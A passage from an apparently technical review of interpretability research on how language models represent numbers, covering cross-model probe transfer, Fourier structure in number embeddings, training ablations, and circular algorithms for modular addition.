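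In ridge regression, the fitted weights depend linearly on the targets. Fitting the whole map and then applying A's probe therefore gives exactly the same result as fitting one ridge regression on B's states, with A's probe scores as the targets. This means that a successfully transferred probe is a new probe trained on B, using A's probe scores as labels. If the fitting texts contain numbers, the labels include A's probe scores for those numbers.

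An orthogonal map, also called a Procrustes map, may only rotate or reflect. With B's and A's centred hidden states as the rows of $X$ and $Y$, the best such map has a closed form:

$$X^{\top}Y = U\Sigma V^{\top},\qquad W = UV^{\top}$$

$XW$ is the closest match to $Y$ that a rotation or reflection can achieve, and the matrix $M$ in the transfer rule is then $W^{\top}$. An orthogonal map could fix the toy example, but it couldn't correct for circles of different relative sizes. A probe that works after an orthogonal transfer is therefore stronger evidence of a shared layout than one that works after a ridge transfer.

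A third option is to use a small neural network as the map. Because the network is nonlinear, there is no matrix to transpose, and researchers have to convert each of B's hidden states before applying A's probe. The network may also do some of the computation itself. Given enough examples, it could learn to build A's number circles out of B's separate digit codes. A high score would then be evidence about the network as much as about the models. The same objection applies to overly powerful probes.

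Zhou and colleagues compared all three kinds of map on about 5,000 translated sentences per language pair, keeping a fifth for testing.

| Map | Correct translation retrieved | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 2.258 |
| Rotation or reflection | 88.7% | 0.689 |
| Linear plus offset | 81.4% | 0.439 |
| Small neural network | 80.9% | 0.456 |

The flexible maps produce vectors closer to the targets but retrieve fewer translations. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because retrieval depends on angles, which a rotation preserves and the other maps distort. The maps could rank differently again for probes. Anyone moving a number probe should therefore choose the map by how well it decodes numbers from the training set, not by its squared error.

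Researchers also have to decide which layers to match. The usual method pairs layers at the same relative depth, so that layer 16 of 32 goes with layer 12 of 24. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, instead predict each layer of one model from a weighted mixture of all the other model's layers. The weights are

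$$\alpha = \operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $Q$ has one learned vector for each layer to be predicted, $K$ has one vector computed from each available layer's hidden state, and $d$ is the length of these vectors. Because $K$ depends on the text, so does the mixture. A matrix and a small network, both shared by all layers, then convert the mixture into the other model's space.

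All these methods require both models to process matching texts. As Zhou and colleagues note, Jha and colleagues (2025) have used a method called vec2vec to translate text embeddings across architectures without paired data. Such a method has to rely on the shapes of the two sets of vectors alone. This would be a serious difficulty if the vectors represented only numbers, evenly spaced on perfect circles. A ring of ten evenly spaced digits fits onto itself in 20 ways, through ten rotations and ten reflections, and only one of these sends every digit to itself. With circles of periods 10, 100 and 1000, adding 1 to every integer and wrapping 999 round to 0 leaves the overall shape unchanged, so an unpaired method couldn't distinguish the correct map from one that turns 437 into 438. It would need additional information from irregularities in the circles or from the vectors of other words.

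### Why a linear map might exist

One theoretical argument starts from the way language models compute probabilities. Write $f(x)$ for the final hidden state after a text $x$, and $g(y)$ for the vector that the model's output layer assigns to the token $y$. The probability of $y$ is proportional to $\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y))$. Now suppose that models A and B assign exactly the same probability to every token after every text. Comparing each token with a fixed token $y_0$ removes the normalising constant:

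$$f_A(x)\cdot\big(g_A(y)-g_A(y_0)\big) = f_B(x)\cdot\big(g_B(y)-g_B(y_0)\big)$$

Choose as many tokens $y$ as A's vector has entries, and make their differences from $y_0$ the columns of two matrices, $L_A$ and $L_B$. If $L_A$ is invertible, then

$$f_A(x) = (L_A^{\top})^{-1}L_B^{\top}\,f_B(x)$$

for every text. The two models' final hidden states are therefore related by a fixed linear map. Researchers call this property linear identifiability, and Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2021) established it for a broad class of models in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*.

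The result applies to the last hidden state, whereas sinusoidal number probes work best in the middle layers. It also assumes that the models share a vocabulary, which Llama and Mistral don't. Most importantly, it assumes that the models produce identical probabilities, while separately trained models produce only similar ones.

Nielsen and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models' probabilities can be very close by the usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, while their representations are dissimilar. For example, suppose both models give the correct next token almost all the probability. Model A gives one wrong token a probability of $10^{-6}$ and another $10^{-12}$, while model B swaps these two values. The divergence between the models is only about 0.00001, because it weights each token by its probability.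 But the equation above uses logarithms of probability ratios, and for this pair of tokens the two models' values differ by 27.6. If such differences vary irregularly from text to text, no single linear map can connect the hidden states.

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, give a different argument, which also covers intermediate layers. They propose that models with the same tokenizer and the same training data draw on one large space of features. If $u$ is a text's position in that space, each model stores a compressed version:

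$$h_A = P_A u + b_A,\qquad h_B = P_B u + b_B$$

To get from B to A, one recovers $u$ from $h_B$ and compresses it again with $P_A$. The recovery generally can't be exact, because $P_B$ has discarded part of $u$, though the derivation treats the result as exact. The map is exact only if B has kept everything that A has kept. Moving a single probe requires only that B retain the features that A's probe reads.

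Bello and colleagues tested the idea by moving steering vectors from smaller models to larger ones in the same family. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's hidden state to change its behaviour. In one example, a vector from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model made the 9-billion-parameter one write about dogs. This fits the hypothesis, but steering can work with a rough map, and decoding an exact integer requires a more accurate one.

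### What transferred probes retain

The easiest case is two models that the same developer trained on the same data. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) used two Pythia models with 70 million and 160 million parameters. The researchers trained linear maps with offsets in both directions at once, with a penalty that pushed each map to undo the other. They then applied probes from the smaller model to the larger one on eight datasets with yes-or-no labels. On average, the transferred probes were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model itself.

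When Chen and colleagues used the map to convert the larger model's states and fed them into the remaining layers of the smaller model, the smaller model's prediction loss rose from 3.60 to 4.21. So the map had lost information that the smaller model needs to predict text, yet the probes still worked. The error formula allows this because a probe uses only a few directions, far fewer than next-token prediction does.

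Sadeghi and Becker ran a harder test, with models from three developers: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They trained probes for the truth of answers and the sentiment of reviews, and transferred them from each model to each of the other two. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive text scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Probes trained on the receiving model itself reached 0.96 to 0.98. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of those probes' advantage over 0.5.

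The share makes transfer look better than it is. For truthfulness from Llama to Qwen, it is 81%, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.87 for the transferred probe and 0.96 for the native one. The transferred probe puts about 13% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 4% for the native probe. Because AUROC flattens out near its maximum, Sadeghi and Becker also report the gap between a probe's scores for positive and negative texts, in units of the scores' spread. The transferred probes kept 65% to 79% of that gap.

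The maps were trained without the truthfulness or sentiment data and fitted it badly, explaining only 13% to 47% of its variance, compared with 48% to 70% on new neutral text. The probes evidently relied on the part that the maps did capture. An orthogonal map did about as well as ridge regression in 10 of the 12 transfers, which suggests that these models differ by little more than a rotation in the directions that matter for the two properties. Both exceptions were sentiment probes moved to Gemma. However, the 12 results aren't independent, because they come from only three models and a peculiarity of any one model affects eight of them.

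A moderate loss on a yes-or-no property can become a large one when a probe has to get several digits right. Suppose a native probe reads each digit of a three-digit number from a dial with 99% accuracy, and the errors in angle are normally distributed and independent. It gets the whole number right 97% of the time. If transfer causes a similar loss, reducing the signal relative to the noise to between 65% and 79% of its former level, accuracy falls to between 91% and 96% per digit and to between 74% and 88% on whole numbers. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows whether number probes would lose the same proportion.

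Other results are weaker. Sudakov and colleagues transferred probes that detect wrong answers to trivia questions among seven models from three families. With their mixture of layers, the average AUROC was 0.66 to 0.69, depending on the relative sizes of the models. A linear map with fixed pairs of layers reached 0.59 to 0.61. Part of the improvement comes from replacing the linear map with a more flexible network, because the same kind of network scored 0.65 to 0.66 with fixed pairs. The comparison doesn't include probes trained directly on the target models, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the transfer lost.

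Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, trained neural networks to convert hidden states between models and checked whether each converted state was closest to the right one of 20 test questions. For three pairs drawn from Qwen2, Phi-3 and Mistral, the match was correct 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. From Qwen2 to FLAN-T5, whose encoder processes text in both directions at once, accuracy was exactly at chance. The paper attributes this failure to architecture. This is plausible, but FLAN-T5 also differs from the other models in its training objective and data. The test is also small. With 20 questions, the 95% confidence interval for a score of 45% runs from 25% to 65%.

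Even when a converted state can be read correctly, the receiving model may not be able to use it. When Cárdenas Piepereit inserted converted states into a model while it was writing, the text moved measurably towards the original question in only one of three pairs. When the inserted state came from "What is the square of 9?", the model wrote about the area of a triangle. Zhou and colleagues had more success with single facts. They took the English model's hidden state for one country, rotated it, and used it to replace another model's hidden state at a different country's name. This made the first country's capital more likely in 66% to 85% of cases, compared with 76% to 98% when both states came from the same model. They describe the effect as flipping the model's prediction, but their measure counts any increase in the capital's probability, even if the model's answer stays the same.

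In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, steering vectors also lost more performance than probes in 11 of 12 transfers, or in 9 of 12 on the measure that doesn't saturate. A successful transfer of a number probe would therefore be evidence that two models encode numbers in corresponding directions, but not that they use those directions in the same way.

### A test for numeric values

The methods for moving a number probe to another model all exist, but the experiment has to avoid several ways of succeeding trivially. The greatest danger is that the map between the models' embeddings will overfit. Like a regression probe, a map trained without a penalty has enough weights to fit the embeddings of 950 training numbers, even if they are paired at random. The held-out numbers must therefore be left out of the training data for both the map and the probe. The 20-part split used by Kadlčík and colleagues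 would work for both.

Even with that precaution, a map fitted on other numbers can be weaker evidence than it seems. If A and B both have circles of periods 10, 100 and 1000, a ridge regression can learn from the training numbers how far to rotate and stretch each circle. The map will then work on held-out numbers regardless of how the circles are oriented in the two models. By the equivalence described above, this amounts to training a new probe on B with A's features as labels. Success would show that both models encode the same waves, which probes trained separately on each model can already show.

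A map fitted on neutral text without any numbers can only learn how the two models' states correspond on other material. If a number probe still works after this conversion, numbers must be related to the rest of the space in a similar way in both models. That would be much stronger evidence of convergence than success with a map fitted on text that includes numbers. Failure would be harder to interpret, because text without numbers may barely use the relevant directions, and the map then couldn't learn how they correspond. Running both versions would show how much the result depends on including numbers.

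| Probe applied to B | What high accuracy on held-out numbers would mean |
|---|---|
| Trained on B | B encodes numbers in a form this type of probe can read; this is the ceiling |
| From A, map fitted on text without numbers | The models place numbers similarly relative to other content |
| From A, ridge map fitted on text with the training numbers | Both models encode the same waves |
| From A, orthogonal map fitted on text with the training numbers | The layouts also agree without any stretching |
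| From A, scrambled map | Something has leaked, because this should fail |

For the scrambled map, researchers would fit the same kind of map after shuffling the pairing between A's states and B's. A stricter version would shuffle only the numbers, pairing the state for 437 in one model with the state for 812 in the other, for example, and leave the remaining text correctly paired. This tests whether the map needs to match particular numbers, or whether a general resemblance between numbers and other words is enough.

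The native probe matters because probes may score low on some models, such as OLMo 2 32B, for reasons unrelated to the map. Even within one model, a probe can fail when the text changes, and *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* found that it can also fail when the notation changes. Researchers should therefore also train the probes on ordinary sentences and use one notation throughout.

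Llama 3 and OLMo 2 are the natural starting point, because they share their number tokens and their number embeddings are already known to be similar. A transfer between models with different tokenizers would be more informative about how general the result is. In the vocabularies that Cacioli compared, "10" is one token in Llama 3, two in Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, and three in Mistral and Phi-3.5, which add a separate space token before the digits. The experiment would have to read each number at its last token, in layers where the model has already combined the digits. It should also report accuracy for each digit separately, because in Mistral the last token already identifies the final digit.

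Tokenizers may even determine whether there is any structure to transfer. Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition and found periodic structure in the embeddings when the tokenizer split numbers into groups of three digits, but not when most numbers were single tokens. A sinusoidal probe trained on the first kind of model would have nothing to read in the second, however good the map between them, and the second model's native probe would show this.

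The pattern of errors would also be informative. If the transferred probe's prediction for the last digit were nearly always two too high, the models would share the circle and the map would be off by a rotation, as in the toy example. If its predictions were right for the last digit but scattered for the hundreds, the models would share the fast waves but not the slow ones. Errors with no pattern could come from a poor map or from different codes, and researchers would have to compare several maps to tell which.

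## Training experiments on why number representations converge

Comparing finished models can show that their representations agree but not why, because models from different developers differ in data, architecture and training method at the same time. Fu and colleagues instead trained their own models, most with about 300 million parameters, and changed one factor at a time. Periodic patterns appeared in the number embeddings of every model they trained on ordinary text, even when they scrambled the numbers in the text. A linear probe could recover a number's last digit from only some of those models.

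### Spikes and remainders

To look for waves, Fu and colleagues put the embeddings of 0 to 999 in order of value and compute, for each frequency $\nu$,

$$F_\nu=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}e(n)\,\exp(-2\pi i\nu n)$$

Here $e(n)$ is the embedding of $n$, $N$ is 1,000, and a wave of period $T$ has the frequency $\nu=1/T$. The complex exponential contains both a cosine and a sine, so $F_\nu$ picks up a wave wherever it starts. The squared length of $F_\nu$ is the power at that frequency, and the powers at all frequencies make up the Fourier spectrum. A pattern that repeats every $T$ integers can also contain faster waves that fit a whole number of times into $T$, so the total power belonging to period $T$ is

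$$\Phi_T=\sum_{\ell=1}^{T-1}\lVert F_{\ell/T}\rVert^2$$

Fu and colleagues found Fourier spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined. The models included GPT-2, DeepSeek-V3, non-transformer models such as Mamba, and the static word embeddings GloVe and FastText. They call this agreement spectral convergence. Their list doesn't include OLMo 2 32B, the known exception to the wave pattern.

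Geometric convergence is a stronger property. It requires that a linear probe, here a logistic regression with one label per remainder, can predict $n \bmod T$ from the embedding of a held-out number. Guessing is right half the time for $T=2$ but only a tenth of the time for $T=10$, so the researchers report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{accuracy}-1/T}{1-1/T}$$

Random guessing gives a $\kappa$ of 0%, and perfect accuracy gives 100%. For the last digit, an accuracy of 55% corresponds to a $\kappa$ of 50%.

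In eight pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, $\kappa$ was at least 98% for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. The models agreed much less on remainders for other divisors.

| Model | Mod 2 | Mod 3 | Mod 7 | Mod 9 | Mod 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.8 | −10.4 | −12.8 | −8.7 | 99.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100.0 | 34.3 | −7.1 | −2.9 | 99.8 |
| Mamba 2.8B | 99.8 | 99.4 | 5.7 | 30.6 | 99.9 |
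| Llama 3 8B | 100.0 | 99.8 | −10.2 | 10.5 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 84.4 | 92.0 | 99.9 |

The shared structure is therefore the part tied to base 10. Some larger or newer models also encode remainders unrelated to the last digit, but they don't all encode the same ones.

Fu and colleagues also probed numbers up to 999,999, reading a middle layer at each number's last token. For the remainder after division by 1,000, $\kappa$ was between 88% and 99%. They call this a harder test because the last token doesn't identify the whole number. But in Llama 3, the last token of a six-digit number is its last three digits, which give the remainder after division by 1,000. Every model was at chance for the remainder after division by 7, which depends on all the digits. The test is therefore weak evidence that the models combine a number's tokens.

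### A spike without readable remainders

A spike at period 10 might seem to guarantee that a probe can read the last digit. Fu and colleagues prove that it doesn't. For each remainder $r$, let $\mu_r$ be the mean embedding of all numbers with that remainder, and let $\mu$ be the mean over all numbers. They show that

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{r=0}^{T-1}\lVert\mu_r-\mu\rVert^2=\frac{\Phi_T}{N}$$

The power at period $T$ thus measures only how far apart the group means are, not how widely the numbers in each group scatter around their own mean.

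Their theorem shows that a spike is necessary but not sufficient for linear probing to succeed. If $\Phi_T=0$, no linear probe can beat chance. But however large $\Phi_T$ is, there are embeddings from which no linear probe can beat chance by more than an arbitrarily small margin.

The proof of the second part uses embeddings with a single entry,

$$e(n)=A\,r+B\,m,\qquad r=n\bmod T,\quad m=\lfloor n/T\rfloor$$

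With $T=2$, $A=1$ and the numbers 0 to 9, $r$ is 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones, and $m$ is the number of earlier pairs.

| $n$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e(n)$ with $B=0.1$ | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| $e(n)$ with $B=1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The power at period 2 is the squared difference between the sum of the even entries and the sum of the odd entries, divided by 10. In both rows, each odd number lies exactly 1 above the even number before it, so the sums differ by 5 and the power is 5²/10 = 2.5.

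A linear classifier for two groups on a line is a threshold. With $B=0.1$, a threshold at 0.7 separates the even numbers from the odd ones with 100% accuracy. With $B=1$, the even numbers occupy 0 to 4 and the odd ones 1 to 5. A threshold at 0.5 then classifies only the number 0 and the five odd numbers correctly, for an accuracy of 60%, and no other threshold does better. The spectrum still has a peak at period 2, because the power at the neighbouring frequency is lower, at 0.69. With 1,000 numbers and a slightly larger $B$, the best possible accuracy would fall to 50.1%.

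The example works because $A$ and $B$ act along the same line. On their project page, Fu and colleagues describe $A$ and $B$ as vectors on "independent axes", but then the example would fail, because a probe could ignore the direction of $B$ and classify every number correctly, however large $B$ was. Variation hides a remainder only when it lies in the directions that the probe needs.

The first part of the theorem also needs a qualification, because it holds for probes that rely on differences between group means but not for every linear classifier. Suppose the embeddings of the integers from 0 onward are −1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, a wave of period 4. The even numbers and the odd numbers both average zero, so $\Phi_2=0$. But labeling embeddings above 0.5 as even and the rest as odd gets all the odd numbers and half the even ones right, for an accuracy of 75%. This part does hold for logistic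 regression, the probe that Fu and colleagues use, because its best fit gives the embedding zero weight when all the means coincide.

The theorem also doesn't apply directly to the trained models. With 1,024 entries per embedding, a linear classifier can fit almost any labels on the training numbers, so when a probe fails on these models, it fails only on held-out numbers.

### What the text contributes

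Spikes can come from the text alone, without a model. Fu and colleagues counted how often each number token occurs in their training text, and the Fourier transform of these counts also had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. Writers use round numbers more than others, which could by itself produce all three spikes. If multiples of 10 were more common by a fixed amount and all other numbers were equally common, the spectrum would have equal peaks at periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. The counts would then distinguish 40 from 43, but not 43 from 47, because those two would be equally common.

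A model almost inevitably learns these frequencies. In the models that Fu and colleagues trained, the input embeddings also serve as the output weights that score possible next tokens. The model has to give common numbers higher scores on average, so their vectors probably have to differ from those of rare numbers in some consistent direction.

To find out what else a model learns from text, the researchers trained the same transformer on altered versions of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, using about 10 billion tokens and the Llama 3 tokenizer. The Isolate versions keep the text the same but divide it into segments with at most 1, 2 or 8 numbers each, and the model can't connect tokens in different segments. The context-length versions cut the text into short windows. Swap Numbers replaces the numbers in each training sequence with numbers that appear one after another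 in other documents. Unigram Replace substitutes numbers drawn at random according to their overall frequency.

| Training condition | $\kappa$ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers per segment | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers per segment | 53.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| One number per segment | 45.0 |
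| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Swap Numbers | 28.8 |
| Unigram Replace | chance |

The spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 remained after all of these changes. Under Unigram Replace, a model can learn only how common each number is, so that information is enough to produce spikes. This makes shared spikes in pretrained models, such as the agreement Štefánik and colleagues found, weaker evidence that their representations converge. Models trained on similar text would share some strong spikes even if they had learned nothing else about numbers.

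When each segment contains only one number, no number can influence how the model processes another, yet the probe still identifies the last digit correctly about half the time. The text around a number must therefore contain clues to its last digit. English ordinal suffixes are an obvious candidate, since "st" follows 21 and 31 while "nd" follows 22 and 32.

Swap Numbers was meant to keep the sequence of numbers and remove their connection to the text, but it probably removes more than that. The new numbers go where the old ones were, so two tokens that were adjacent in their source, such as the two parts of 43712, can end up a paragraph apart. The score of 28.8 may therefore understate how much a model can learn from numbers that occur together. The increase from 45.0 to 77.2 as segments grow from one number to eight is better evidence that occurring together matters.

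$\kappa$ doesn't measure how much information an embedding contains. On the original text, $\kappa$ was 85.4 for division by 10 (about 87% accuracy) but only 63.5 for division by 5 (about 71%). The last digit determines the remainder after division by 5, so the information was there, but the second probe didn't recover all of it. On a circle of period 10, the digits 2 and 7 are directly opposite each other but leave the same remainder after division by 5, so the mean of their group is the centre of the circle. The same is true of every other group. A linear probe for division by 5 therefore needs a wave of period 5, which was evidently weaker in this model. In the large pretrained models, both probes were nearly perfect.

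Geometric convergence may help with arithmetic. Fu and colleagues further trained two of their models on six-digit and nine-digit addition, and the model first trained on the original text learned much faster than the one first trained on Unigram Replace. However, Unigram Replace removes all information in the text about how numbers are used, so the advantage may not come from the arrangement of the embeddings.

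### How co-occurrence can produce waves

These experiments show that co-occurrence matters but not how it turns into geometry. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive the geometry mathematically for simple word embedding models such as word2vec. These models learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Their vectors approximate the leading eigenvectors of a table with the entries

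$$M_{ij}\approx\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur together, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities. An entry is positive if the two words occur together more often than chance would produce.

Now suppose that the entry depends only on the distance between the items, so that January and March are related exactly as strongly as June and August. Write $C(d)$ for the entry at distance $d$, and let the items form a ring, as the months do. Multiplying the table by a cosine wave gives

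$$\sum_j C(i-j)\cos(kj)=\sum_d C(d)\cos\big(k(i-d)\big)=\lambda_k\cos(ki),\qquad \lambda_k=\sum_d C(d)\cos(kd)$$

The sine terms cancel because $C$ is the same in both directions. This leaves the same wave multiplied by a constant, so the wave is an eigenvector. The sine wave of the same frequency has the same constant, so the two waves together place the items on a circle with a radius proportional to $\sqrt{\lambda_k}$. The circles come from the symmetry of the text, not from anything built into the model, so any two such models trained on text with the same symmetry will have them.

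Karkada and colleagues found that months and years in Wikipedia roughly follow this rule, with co-occurrence falling off exponentially with distance. In that case, $\lambda_k$ shrinks as frequency rises, so low-frequency waves dominate. Months form a circle with smaller ripples, while years form an open curve because they don't wrap around. The same shapes appeared in the internal representations of a large language model.

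The theory also helps explain why a linear regression can recover a rough value from vectors made of waves. One wave doesn't rise steadily, but a sum of many waves can come close to a straight line. For 1,000 numbers on a ring and no noise, the best combination of waves that complete up to $r$ cycles leaves the share of the variance

$$1-\frac{6}{\pi^2}\sum_{n=1}^{r}\frac{1}{n^2}$$

The typical error falls from about 180 with one wave to about 70 with ten and 22 with a hundred. Zhu and colleagues' regressions also had high correlation but poor exact recovery.

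In this theory, co-occurrence that falls off smoothly with distance does not produce the spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, because the power then also falls smoothly with frequency. A spike at period 10 would arise if $C(d)$ had bumps at distances of 10, 20 and 30, which would mean that 437 occurs with 447 more often than with 446, relative to how common they are. Karkada and colleagues tested months, years and places but not the integers from 0 to 999, so their account of numbers is an extrapolation. Counting how often integers co-occur at each distance would test it.

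In an experiment that closely resembles the Isolate condition, Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia table and computed the embeddings again. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because other words also depend on the time of year. "Ski", for instance, occurs more often with December than with August. They prove that when many words depend on one hidden variable, changing the entries for a few of them barely affects the leading waves. Numbers could work the same way, with the last digit as the hidden variable and ordinal endings among the words that depend on it. That would fit the $\kappa$ of 45.0 that Fu and colleagues obtained when numbers couldn't interact.

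### Architecture and optimizer

Fu and colleagues next kept the original text and varied the model and the optimizer, the rule that adjusts the model's weights during training. They compared a transformer with two newer recurrent networks, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, which read text in order and keep a memory of fixed size. They also trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network from 1997.

| Architecture | $\kappa$ for the last digit with Muon | With AdamW |
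|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM, 12 layers | not trained | near chance |

Word2vec, trained on the same text, reached 29.3. All of these models had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10.

The optimizer had no consistent effect. Muon did better with two architectures and AdamW with the third. The researchers used the same learning rates for all three architectures, and different rates might change the ranking. The smaller differences in the table are therefore poor evidence for preferring either optimizer.

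The LSTM is the clearest case of a spike without readable remainders. Its power at period 10 was larger than the transformer's, but the probe was at chance. To explain this, Fu and colleagues compare two kinds of variation. Let $S_B$ describe how the group means vary around the overall mean, and $S_W$ how the numbers vary around their own group's mean. For a direction $v$, the ratio

$$\frac{v^{\top}S_Bv}{v^{\top}S_Wv}$$

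is large if the groups are far apart and compact along $v$. The highest ratio over all directions was about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM than in the transformer. In the LSTM, the variation within groups was also extremely uneven, with 8,569 times as much in the strongest direction as in the weakest.

Fu and colleagues attribute the failure to this unevenness, because it can hide the wave under other variation. But their formula gives only upper and lower bounds on the highest ratio. For the last digit, these bounds differ by a factor of nine times the unevenness, or about 77,000, so failure is possible but can't be predicted from the unevenness.

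The paper also attributes the failure to the LSTM's architecture, since a version with 4 layers did no better than one with 12. But a small change removed much of the failure. With residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output as in a transformer, $\kappa$ rose to 85 for division by 2 and to 39 for the last digit, and the unevenness fell to 1,048. The original LSTM also lacked the other models' normalisation layers and had only 101 million parameters outside its embeddings, compared with the transformer's 189 million. It may plausibly have trained poorly and learned little about numbers beyond their frequencies, since its spectrum closely resembled that of the raw counts. The result doesn't show that LSTMs, let alone recurrent networks in general, can't learn the structure.

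### Learning numbers from addition alone

Geometric convergence can also arise without ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on addition problems alone. With numbers of up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens, $\kappa$ was nearly perfect for division by 2, 5 and 10 under both optimizers.

The tokens explain why. In 437,812 + 290,355 = 728,167, the last tokens are 812 and 355. They add up to 1,167, so the model has to write 167 and carry 1. In general, each token of the answer is

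$$c_i=(a_i+b_i+\gamma_i)\bmod 1000$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the corresponding tokens of the two numbers and $\gamma_i$ is the carry, 0 or 1. A dial suits this task if dropping the 1,000 leaves it in the same position. On a dial of period 10, 1,167 and 167 share a mark. On a dial of period 7 they don't, because the remainders are 5 and 6. Only periods that divide 1,000 work for every sum, and these include 2, 5 and 10.

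When every number and sum is below 1,000, no sum wraps around, and a dial of period 7 works as well as one of period 10. In that setting, the spikes varied with the optimizer and the random seed, and $\kappa$ stayed near chance. With AdamW, one of two runs memorised for a long period and then suddenly learned to solve new problems, while the other never did. A transformer can therefore learn to add single-token numbers without separating them by last digit.

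The two settings differ in more than wrapping. Only about 500,000 different problems have sums below 1,000, so the models saw each one roughly a thousand times and could have memorised it. The comparison of tokenizers on six-digit addition is better controlled because it uses the same problems and changes only how they are split into tokens. But a vocabulary with a token for nearly every six-digit number also gives the model far fewer examples of each token.

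To test whether the periods come from base 10, Fu and colleagues wrote the six-digit problems in other bases. In base 15, the probes were perfect for division by 3, 5 and 15. This is strong evidence that the periods depend on the numeral system. But in base 16, the spikes fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes did no better than chance.

Fu and colleagues explain the difference with the Chinese remainder theorem. It implies that a number's remainders after division by 2 and 5 determine its last digit in base 10, and that its remainders after division by 3 and 5 determine its last digit in base 15. The last digit in base 16 can't be split this way, because 16's only prime factor is 2. They conclude that training in base 16 gives a model too little incentive to learn the remainders for smaller divisors.

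This explanation is doubtful. A carry in base 16 leaves dials of periods 2, 4, 8 and 16 unchanged, so they are as useful there as periods 2, 5 and 10 are in base 10. Networks can also learn waves without coprime factors. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) trained networks directly on remainders with many different divisors, including primes and powers of 2 such as 64 and 256. They found waves throughout and concluded that the divisor had little effect on what a network learned. Training directly on remainders is an easier setting, but the lack of a coprime split can't be the whole reason for the failure in base 16.

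### One task, one algorithm?

Modular addition, in which a network must compute $(a+b)\bmod p$, has long been a test case for whether networks trained on the same task end up alike. Researchers widely agree on how the networks represent the inputs, but not on what the networks do next. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies in which the networks arranged the numbers on circles.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers with $p=59$ and described two algorithms, which can both be illustrated on a dial with ten marks. The Clock algorithm adds the two numbers' angles. For 3 and 4, this gives 108° + 144° = 252°, the mark for 7. To add the angles, the network has to multiply cosines and sines, which attention can do.

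The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The average of 3 and 4 lies at 126°, inside the circle, and doubling that angle also gives 252°. This requires only absolute values, which are easier for an ordinary network layer to compute. But the average of 1 and 6, which lie opposite each other, is the centre of the circle, and its angle is undefined. The scores for a candidate answer $c$ differ accordingly:

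$$Q_{\text{Clock}}=\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),\qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}}=\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

where $w$ is the angle between successive integers. The extra factor in the Pizza score shrinks to zero as the two points approach opposite sides.

Zhong and colleagues found the Pizza pattern in a transformer with fixed, uniform attention. Its scores depended strongly on $a-b$, and for single circles the Pizza formula explained 99% of their variance, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. The network compensated for its weakness on pairs of numbers at opposite points on a circle by using several circles with different frequencies. It was right 32.8% of the time with one circle and 91.4% with three. A transformer with ordinary attention behaved more like the Clock. Changing the attention strength or width could switch a network between the two algorithms.

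*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that their evidence for the doubling step came from running the network on every possible input. That evidence shows that the layer doubles the angle, but not how it does so.

McCracken and colleagues argue that both algorithms are versions of a more general one. Each neuron responds to a wave in $a$ and a wave in $b$ of the same frequency, so it is active for a set of answers near the correct one on that frequency's circle. Combining several frequencies rules out every answer except the correct one. They prove that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only logarithmically with $p$.

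Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and reject the distinction between Clock and Pizza. They write the input to a neuron in the first layer after attention as

$$\cos(wa+\phi_L)+\cos(wb+\phi_R)$$

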